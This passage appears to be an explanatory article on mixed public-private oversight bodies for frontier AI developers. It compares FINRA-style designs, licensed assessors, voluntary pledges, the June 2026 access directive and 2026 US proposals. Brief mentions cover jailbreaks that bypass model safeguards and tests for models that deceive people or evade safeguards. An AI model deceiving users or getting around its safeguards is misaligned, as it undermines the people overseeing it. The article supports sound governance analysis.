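# Mixed public-private bodies for overseeing AI companies

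## What a mixed oversight body is

In a mixed oversight body, public officials share seats, staff, funding or powers with private experts or with the industry the body oversees. Such bodies have overseen American financial markets since 1934. In 2025 and 2026, company executives, legislators and researchers put forward several plans for such a body to oversee AI companies.

People debating these plans often confuse two questions. The first is who oversees the AI companies: who tells them what counts as a safe model, who checks that they comply, and who can stop them. The second is who oversees that overseer: who picks its board, approves its rules, hears appeals against its decisions and can take its powers away. A plan may answer one question well and leave the other open.

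The Washington Examiner, an American newspaper, has published opposite verdicts on the same kind of body. In September 2025 it ran an article that argued for abolishing the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokers, on the ground that such organisations hold governmental power but are opaque and unaccountable. Less than a year later, its *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) said a similar body might be the right fit for AI, because the technology develops at a different pace from federal rulemaking. Both arguments can be true because they apparently address different questions, the first about controlling the overseer and the second about controlling the companies.

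### Which companies

The plans target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A statute must define this group more precisely. Some drafters use the computing power used to train a model, as the European Union did in its AI Act, and others use the size of the company's finances. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes starting with any organisation that maintains a model trained with 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold when he wrote in July 2026.

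Thomas concedes that the threshold is based on the scale of training, which gives little direct information about what a model can do, so he wants a test of capabilities to replace it eventually. He would also let the government designate individual companies that had clearly organized their business to stay below the threshold. Whoever changes the threshold has real power because they decide who bears the costs of the rules and, in some designs, who votes on them. Established companies would like to set it to their own advantage, so Thomas gives the job to a government agency and has the industry's body only advise.

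### From government agency to voluntary pledge

Oversight of an industry can take several institutional forms, and the share of private involvement grows as one moves down this table.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who checks compliance | Who punishes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The agency, within a statute | Agency staff | The agency and the courts | Usually taxpayers, sometimes the companies through a levy |
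| Agency that licenses private assessors | The agency, or an expert group under it | The licensed assessors | The agency, which can also withdraw an assessor's licence | Usually the company under assessment, with public money for the agency |
| Self-regulatory organisation under a supervising agency | The organisation, with the agency's approval | The organisation's examiners | The organisation, with appeal to the agency and then the courts | The industry, through fees or a levy |
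| Voluntary self-regulation | The companies | The companies, or auditors they hire | Nobody, apart from customers and the press | The companies |

A government agency is overseen in the most familiar way, by the president, the legislature and the courts, but it has difficulty overseeing AI companies. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a regulator needs details of training data, training techniques and safety evaluations, which are either trade secrets or know-how held by company staff. Even if companies handed these details over, rigid rules on government hiring and pay make it hard to recruit people who could interpret them.

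A purely public agency is not a mixed body, but the distinction is not sharp. Congress could in principle let an agency pay market salaries, live on a levy (a compulsory charge on the companies it regulates) and seat industry experts on its technical committees. Such an agency would draw staff and funding from the private sector, so it would be mixed in practice even if it were not called that. The European Union's AI Act also blurs the distinction. It is direct regulation, but as Thomas notes, it leaves the technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants.

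Under the licensing form, the government keeps control of the rules and private organisations do the inspections. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI systems. In one version, which its proponents call "regulatory markets", an expert group sets mandatory standards and licenses auditors, and a company may not deploy a model until one of those auditors approves it. Other versions make verification voluntary and reward companies that seek it. California's bill SB 813 would have offered those companies some protection from liability.

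Thomas objects that the expert group cannot tell whether its auditors' results are valid without running its own tests, duplicating their work. This seems right when the standard is an outcome ("the model must not help anyone build a pathogen") and less of a problem when it is a procedure ("run these tests and keep the records"), which an inspector can verify on paper. An assessor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to please it, and the threat of losing the licence has to outweigh that reason.

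A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by the industry it covers, that writes and enforces rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. Unlike an ordinary trade association, it has compulsory membership, and its rules bind members with the force of law. FINRA is the best-known example. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, it was the template for a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and for another under review at the White House in July 2026.

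The supervising agency sits above the body and approves, reviews or can overturn what it does. In Thomas's July design, the agency would approve the body's rules or send them back, approve its budget, hear appeals from its decisions, and punish companies directly if the body failed to. It could also examine and sanction the body itself.

Lawyers call this arrangement delegation, meaning that a legislature or agency hands part of its power to another body, public or private. Claims Journal (2026) says that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, "essentially farms out oversight". FINRA is outside the government, but its authority comes from the SEC. Some designers would delegate to several bodies at once. In a scheme called "private governance", the government certifies several private bodies, companies choose one to join, and membership shields them from some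 liability. If a body loses its certificate because of one member's lapse, every member loses the shield, so careful companies have a reason to avoid bodies with lax members.

Voluntary self-regulation needs no delegation because nobody receives public power. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an association through which most of the leading American developers coordinate how they manage risk. Another is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in late September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcement and that President Trump described the agreement as "morally binding".

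On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. This arrangement is a borderline case of a mixed body. Officials and executives set the dates together, but a company that missed one would face no legal penalty under the accord, and the auditors are not IVOs, since they need no government licence. Three of the signatories have also planned a standards body without any government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes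 Shape* reported.

A company can make a stronger commitment than this. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on its platforms. Meta has agreed to treat the board's rulings on individual cases as binding, but its broader recommendations are only advisory. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the board defends it as a working model but openly acknowledges Meta's role in it. Meta chose many of the first members, although the board now recruits its own, and Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. No public authority oversees either Meta or the board in this arrangement.

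All of these forms are open to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Companies can lobby an agency, choose lenient assessors, or win over a self-regulatory organisation through its board seats and budget. Under a voluntary pledge, the overseer and the overseen are largely the same people, so the overseer has little independence to begin with.

### Who takes part, and to whom they answer

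The usual case for mixed bodies is that government and industry each lack something. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes a technical deficit among regulators, who cannot keep up with development cycles of weeks and months, and a democratic deficit among companies, which decide every day whose data to use and what risks to accept. Fathom has a stake in this argument because it promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), but the distinction between the two deficits is a useful starting point.

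Elected officials can supply the democratic part of a mixed body, because voters can remove them. How much they supply depends on their role. An official who sits on the body votes on particular rules and models, and has to defend those votes in public. The drawback is that a politician who faces an election, and probably has no technical training, decides individual cases. Trump told reporters after the September meeting that it was very hard for somebody to come in and get into these models. An official who appoints the members chooses what kind of people will decide, and then has to accept their decisions unless the law also allows dismissal at will. An official who reviews the work acts afterwards, through hearings, a veto or a change in the statute. "Democratic control" can refer to any of these roles, though they work very differently in practice.

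Thomas's July design keeps elected officials off the board. The president would influence the board through the supervising agency, which could veto a candidate but could not dismiss a sitting member.

Career regulators know how to write an enforceable rule, run an inspection and build a case that survives appeal, but they may not understand the technology. Thomas credits the SEC with unmatched experience of supervising self-regulatory organisations but finds it unequipped to evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. Career staff answer to the head of their agency, who in the United States now answers to the president. The president can dismiss the leaders even of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. Staff can also have more direct ties to the White House than the formal reporting lines show. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Center for Advancing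 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Technical experts from outside government, such as academics, engineers and professional auditors, can design tests and understand the results. Their employers, contracts or concern for their reputations constrain them, but they answer to the public only if the body's rules require it. Some will have worked for a frontier developer, and others may hope to.

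Companies bring money and knowledge of models that nobody outside has seen, but they answer to their owners. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that those who might gain from weak oversight should not write them. ARI and a coalition of other groups made the same demand of the Senate in September, asking for government-set standards and compulsory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). In a self-regulatory organisation, by contrast, the industry writes the first draft of the rules, and others must approve it as a safeguard.

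A mixed board has industry members, who come from the regulated companies, and public members, who have no ties to those companies. FINRA considers a member independent if they have no material business relationship with an industry member. Under that test, a law professor or a former official can be a public member even if no part of the public chose them.

A body with "public" seats can therefore easily leave out ordinary people. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the important decisions in private meetings, and asks that any new structure be representative as well as transparent and accountable. *Toward Representative AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, suggests that the public define the values and that experts concentrate on the issues that matter most to the public. The piece draws on its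 author's time at Meta, which worked with a Stanford laboratory to bring members of the public together for structured deliberation on how companies should design AI. Such exercises give people a say in the standards but no vote on a particular model.

### The four jobs

"Oversight" covers four jobs: setting standards, testing, deciding on release, and enforcement. One body can do all four, or several can share them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, outlines a system that divides them among many organisations. Technical organisations would write and update the standards for evaluating models. Accredited evaluators would test models before deployment and monitor them afterwards. A self-regulatory organisation might investigate weak safeguards, require repairs or recommend that a model lose its certification. A federal agency would oversee the system and approve or review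 the most important standards.

Testing a model and deciding whether it can be released are separate jobs, and they are the two that readers of a proposal most easily confuse. "Pre-release review" means that outsiders test a model before the public can use it, but the term doesn't specify what happens if the model does badly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the federal framework that OpenAI published in June 2026, finds that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment. A rival framework would let the government block or reverse one. The two jobs can also go to different bodies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three federal bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), relies on IVOs for testing but makes release depend on a government licence.

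Thomas would separate the staff who design the tests from the staff who enforce the rules, even within a single organisation. Enforcement would consist mostly of inspectors auditing a developer's practices, from data selection to monitoring after release. If the developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first look for a remedy, with a formal hearing only if they could not agree.

Thomas's April article illustrates these jobs in order with a hypothetical case in which the Frontier Model Forum has become a self-regulatory organisation. Under its rules, any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must go through further safety tests (the standard). A developer's new model crosses the threshold, so the developer must submit the results of those tests (testing). The results are inadequate, so the developer must improve the safeguards or hold the model back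 (the decision on release). If it releases the model without completing the process, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine (enforcement). If the Forum fails to act, a supervising agency with its own enforcement powers can sue to have the model suspended.

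## Deciding whether a mixed body is needed

People who want a mixed body tend to combine several arguments: that the companies hold the expertise, that governments pay badly and hire slowly, that rules go out of date, that companies lack the legitimacy to regulate themselves, and that officials left alone may act erratically. Even if all of these claims are true, a mixed body might be unnecessary, because a better public agency could solve the same problems. To justify a mixed body, an argument must therefore be correct and must favour such a body over the best agency that Congress could create.

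### Expertise and information

In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Congress was not the expert on AI because its members were not in the frontier labs (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants binding regulation, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he accepts the broader point that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated tradeoffs.

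Expertise differs from information, and outsiders can acquire expertise without giving the industry a seat. Gadinis (2026) points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across the board) and published the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models from four labs.

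Information is harder to get and much harder to pass on. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access but kept the right to redact any non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential details that could help other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence behind them. The public therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

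Putting company representatives on a board would not obviously help with this. It might make things worse, since a developer has more reason to withhold a secret if its rivals have seats. A legal right of access would help more, and Congress could give that right to an agency, a mixed body or a private auditor. Anthropic has proposed something similar. Under its framework, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 813* (2026), an independent evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, then publish its view of whether the redactions were appropriate.

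### Pay and hiring

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues for industry funding because a self-regulatory organisation that companies fund can pay market wages without regard to government salary limits. The shortage of staff matters most when an evaluator has a deadline. In the federal framework that OpenAI published in June, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluator missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a check constrains developers only as far as the evaluator has the capacity to carry it out, so the agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

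This is a good argument for paying testers well but a weaker one for a mixed body, since Congress could let an agency pay the same wages or give it more money. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a bipartisan draft bill that would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year. That could pay for computing time and outside contractors, but it would not by itself raise federal salaries to what frontier labs pay.

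The proposal's response to the worry about capture is that companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, which a self-regulatory organisation would replace with a formal public process. This is probably too optimistic, because a company with a vote inside the body could lobby Congress and the supervising agency as before.

### Speed

METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

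| Time between revisions of a standard | Doublings | Growth in the length of task AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times |

A year is a realistic interval between reviews of a standard. The mid-2026 version of California's SB 813 would have required a new commission to review its standards at least annually. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A standard written then and left unchanged for a year would govern models that can handle about 270 hours of skilled work, or nearly seven working weeks.

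The calculation relies on a narrow measure. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* METR warns that they are "cleaner" than most real work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. A model that can complete tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous, and its ability to help with a biological weapon may grow faster or slower than its ability to write software. How quickly a rule becomes outdated also depends on its wording. A duty to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft could remain useful for years, while a fixed list of test questions may become useless in months.

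Even if the tenfold figure is right, it is little help in deciding who should write the standard. The whole interval between revisions matters, including approval. Suppose a private body redrafts its tests in three months and its supervising agency takes another six to approve them. Over those nine months the horizon grows 5.7 times. If an agency instead revised its own rules every six months, the horizon would grow only 3.2 times between revisions. The House's FRONTIER Act, according to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026), would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to complete each of three rulemakings, so Congress can at least ask an agency to move that fast.

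A legal requirement may not be enough to make the government act quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Mixed membership doesn't guarantee speed either, since SB 813 gave a commission with business, academic, labour and government members a review that was only annual. The need for speed is a reason to keep detailed tests out of statutes and formal rules, and to give them to someone who can change them within months. A mixed body can do this only if its supervising agency approves changes quickly or lets new tests take effect before reviewing them.

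### The legitimacy of companies

Even well-intentioned companies that regulate themselves face competitive pressure to weaken their safety commitments. On 25 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place. Its chief scientist, quoted in Just Security, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A rule that binds every developer removes that excuse. An article in Lawfare calls this pressure the collective action problem at the heart of AI risk, and adds that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows.

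Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to self-regulation in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* because he thinks somebody has to make the labs decide in the public interest. After the White House and the companies announced their Joint Commitment, Wheeler (2026) raised the same objection to it in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, arguing that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but he also thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

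Some critics extend the objection to mixed bodies. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who considers self-regulation unworkable because most technology vendors lack the capacity for it and would face conflicts of interest. Another analyst called the plan of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a "self-serving roadmap". The strength of the objection depends on how much control the industry keeps. If a public agency approves the rules and can punish companies itself, Wheeler's complaint about the accord is much weaker. Still, legitimacy is a reason to put companies under public authority, which an ordinary agency would do more fully than a mixed body.

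### Erratic officials and the interventions of June 2026

The argument against leaving oversight to officials alone rests largely on events in June 2026. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a US government directive, issued under national security authorities, that suspended access to them for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could ensure compliance only by disabling both models for all customers.

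The government was concerned that people could get around the models' safeguards. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported that the Commerce Department acted after officials found ways to do so. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specifics. It had reviewed a demonstration of what it believed to be the technique, which had turned up a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

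The two sides disagreed about how much a partial bypass matters. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant, so a standard of no bypasses would keep every model off the market. Officials may have had a more reasonable standard in mind, or evidence that Anthropic had not seen, but they published neither. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access, still without an explanation.

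OpenAI had a similar but quieter experience, making significant changes at the government's request before it released its latest Sol model. Claims Journal reported that both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still counselled the president, opposed any government approval of models, saying America was "tying itself in knots" while a Chinese competitor caught up.

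Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk after Amodei resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and some observers suspected political retaliation. When the government gives a company in that position an order without reasons, the company cannot tell whether the order reflects a judgment about safety or the earlier dispute.

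In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked about procedures that had not been set out: which agencies and officials evaluate models and decide on their release, under what legal authority outside experts might take part, and what notice and chance to rebut a company receives.

Congress could pass a statute requiring written reasons, a published standard and an appeal to a court, whether a mixed body or the Commerce Department makes the decisions. Creating a mixed body would not have stopped the June order, because the power to control exports would have stayed where it was. Unless Congress also limits that power, a company could pass the new body's review and still have to switch off its model.

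### The rival answers

On 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei published his plan to model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these kinds, and there would be protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

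This approach is attractive because everyone knows who decides and on what grounds. A company whose aircraft fails certification can't fly it, whatever its competitors are doing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is fair, since a large lab can spread the cost of testing over more revenue than a small one, although a high threshold would exempt small developers. Amodei's plan is also compatible with a mixed system, since he would accept either a government agency or government-authorised private organisations as the testers.

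According to Gadinis, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place. The pause would address the concern that government moves too slowly to oversee AI, because the agency would no longer be writing rules for last year's models. The public could also hold one secretary responsible. But the pause would delay useful models too, and the plan depends on other countries also pausing, or on Americans accepting that they might not.

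Senate Majority Leader John Thune has worked on a narrower bill with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the draft as it stood in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The federal government could block some models that it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests.

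Thune asks for a "light touch", and his approach needs less new administrative structure than a department would. A right to go to court would also have given Anthropic a clear way to contest an order like the one in June. The difficulty is the unresolved dispute over testing, because an office that can block a model but cannot evaluate it has to rely on someone else's test results.

**Competing licensed regulators.** In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed requiring each AI company to buy its supervision from one of several competing regulators. Unlike auditors licensed to apply a set standard, these regulators would choose their own methods, such as hardware, risk assessment tools or systems for handling complaints. The government would set only the outcomes and check whether each regulator achieves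 them.

The main benefit of competing regulators is that they could try several ways to supervise a frontier developer, since nobody yet knows which is best. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on this idea, predicts that advanced AI will itself let small teams do much more of this work, so competition would help society discover new ways to govern.

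Hadfield and Clark would have the government set how well private regulators must achieve public goals, and let them compete on cost and convenience, so that they can't win customers by being lenient. This works only if the government can measure the outcome, and a catastrophe that has not happened yet is hard to measure. The regulators would also have only a handful of frontier developers as customers, so losing one could mean losing a large part of their income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the model will not work in all circumstances, and frontier AI may be one of the harder ones.

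**Independent standards and auditors.** Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, starts from what companies already do. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But companies cannot independently confirm that their own reviews took place, so he would borrow an arrangement from accounting, in which an independent board writes a standard and auditors check each lab against it. He distrusts the agency plans because each ultimately relies on an official whom the president can dismiss.

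The plan is inexpensive and could start soon, since much of what the auditors would inspect already exists. It also relies on checks that outsiders do well. But an audit of procedure can show that a lab ran every required test without showing whether the tests were any good. Someone must still have the power to stop a release when a lab fails an audit.

One option is to create no new body. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The White House's earlier National Policy Framework made a fuller case. According to IAPP's summary, it said Congress should "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on existing agencies for each sector and on industry-led standards. Existing regulators already understand their fields, such as drugs or banking, so they can judge what AI does there. Presidential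 action is also fast. The June directive, for example, came three days after the models' release.

That directive also shows the problem with relying on the president. It came quickly, but without a published standard, reasons or a stated route of appeal. Sector agencies have no clear responsibility for a general-purpose model that might help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Trump may not be firmly opposed to guardrails. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) quotes Thune as saying the president was "not really dug in" against them, and the White House announced the Joint Commitment with the companies later that month.

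### Adding a public-interest group

Most of these plans divide power between government and industry. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued for adding a third participant, an arrangement they called tripartism. A public-interest group would receive all the information the regulator has, join the regulator's negotiations with companies, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

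Ayres and Braithwaite draw on game theory. Over many encounters, a regulator and a company both do better if the company complies willingly and the regulator forgives small lapses than if the company evades the rules and the regulator punishes every breach. But the closeness that makes this cooperation possible also makes it easier for the company to capture the regulator. An outside group that sees the same files as the regulator and can bring its own case makes a corrupt bargain harder to hide, and the company would have to win over the group too. Other groups can compete for the group's seat, which gives it a reason to stay alert. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a zealous group could also wreck useful cooperation.

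An article in Just Security reaches a similar conclusion from experience on Meta's Oversight Board, but proposes a third layer outside both government and companies. This layer would include oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users. Such groups would keep their independence more easily than a group with a seat inside the mixed body, but they would also know less.

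Giving advocacy groups full access to information is the part of tripartism that fits AI worst. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in their Council on Foreign Relations article that a body with pre-release access to every frontier lab would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage, and that its findings could be national security assets. Few advocacy groups could protect such material. A workable version might let a group take part in setting standards, see the reasons for each decision and challenge it in court, while only staff with security clearance see the most dangerous results.

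### A test for each job

The answer can differ from one job to the next, so a designer should put three questions to each job separately:

- Would the government still lack the people or information if Congress let it pay market wages and demand company records? If so, private members have something to add.
- Does the work need revision every few months, and would a mixed body finish sooner once the supervising agency's approval is counted? If so, there is a case for moving the work out of the agency.
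- Does the decision settle how much risk the public must bear, or stop a company from selling its product? If so, a public official should make it and answer for it.

The best case for a mixed body is in writing test standards. The people who know how a new model might fail are often the ones who built it, and tests quickly become outdated. Higher pay would bring some of these people into government, but their knowledge would not stay current after they left the lab. Deciding how much risk is acceptable, however, requires no inside knowledge of a lab and affects everyone. A sensible division is for a mixed body to write and revise the test methods and for a public authority to set the maximum risk allowed.

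**Running tests** requires skilled staff, computing power and access to unreleased models, but developers don't need to share control. A government can run the tests, as Britain's institute does, and so can a nonprofit, as METR does. The choice between public and private testers depends mostly on capacity. If Congress will not pay for enough public testers, using licensed private ones is better than missing the deadline. Tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons should probably stay with the government in either case.

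The case for a mixed body is weakest for **blocking a release**. The decision needs expert evidence, but an official can receive that as a recommendation. Blocking a release also takes away a company's right to sell and may have to happen within hours, which is awkward for a board whose members represent different interests. The June directive suggests that the law should require a published standard, written reasons and a prompt appeal when an official blocks a release. The Cato Institute's outline of a self-regulatory system also leaves a federal agency with the final word on any decision that could prevent a lab from deploying a model.

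## The designs proposed in the United States in 2026

Six designs for overseeing frontier developers appeared in the United States between June and December 2026. Three are modeled on FINRA: one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, and one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning among themselves. Two members of the House have instead proposed licensing private assessors. A stock exchange wants to add AI safety to its listing standards, and a former Commerce Department adviser has asked Congress for a temporary commission. None of the six was operating by 5 December.

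### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July, a month after the government's order against Anthropic's models. He leaves open whether the body would be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation. The choice matters because a partnership might only run tests, while a self-regulatory organisation can bind its members. He doesn't name a supervising agency, but he wants the body to work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that bear on national security.

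In his essay, Demis Hassabis promises a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but this wording would allow an industry majority. He went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with a majority of independent experts, such as Turing Award winners, alongside industry, government and open-source members. He has not explained who would appoint the members. Industry would provide most of the funding, since the body would need to hire top researchers and buy enough computing power to test models on a large scale.

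The process would run as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets certain of these thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
2. The lab shares the model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
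4. After release, the lab and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities.
5. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the American market.

Under Hassabis's plan, labs would hand over their models "up to 30 days" before launch. A lab that did so two days before launch would apparently comply, so a statute based on this plan would also need a minimum. The plan does better on keeping tests current, since Hassabis suggests updating them quarterly at first. The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to do well on the questions.

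The weakest part of Hassabis's proposal is the move from voluntary to compulsory review. He does not settle who would decide that the tests work well enough to justify it. If the labs that fund the body had a say in that decision, they could keep review voluntary for years. Making review compulsory would also require legal authority that a private body does not have.

Open models are another problem. The framework would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, but once a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, Americans can download them whether or not the model passed. Hassabis himself warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous capabilities.

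He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger grows. No other design on the list includes this power.

The plan won quick support. Claims Journal lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who praised it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all want outsiders to test frontier models before release, and want a body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can limit access to models it considers too dangerous. They disagree about who should hold the authority. Amodei prefers something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration. Hassabis hoped the body he proposed would be running before the end of 2026.

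### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped to develop. The plan had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, but President Trump had not yet seen it. According to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's inconsistency. Both industries would play a larger part in setting safety standards, which is unusual because Wall Street firms would be helping to write rules for their own suppliers.

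Accounts of the plan differ on whether the SEC or a Treasury official would supervise the body. The July version put the body under the SEC. Claims Journal reports this directly. Lawfare and Nguyen and colleagues also report it, but both rely on Bloomberg, so the three accounts amount to one piece of reporting. Any account in which the body answers to a Treasury official must describe a different version. Bessent's role in drafting the plan does not show that his department would supervise the body.

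Even the July version left the legal form unclear. Bloomberg's sources described an "independent regulatory agency" similar to FINRA, but FINRA is a private organisation. Unlike a private body, a government agency would have federal employees and, usually, federal pay scales. The sources could not say how the body would raise money, what tests it would run, or how involved the SEC would be.

It is also unclear whether review would have been compulsory. According to Claims Journal, the plan is more consistent with an earlier Trump order, which set out a voluntary review system, than with the June directive. Bessent had defended an order of that kind before the Senate in early June and told Senator Mark Warner that it struck a very good balance between innovation and safety. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) describes the order as recommending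 but not requiring cooperation.

By August the administration had drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, but the order failed to win enough internal support. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* relied on two people who had seen a draft. The order is separate from the July plan and may not have kept the SEC as supervisor.

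### The companies' own Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a body with federal oversight, but when the order stalled, they went ahead without it. They were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis.

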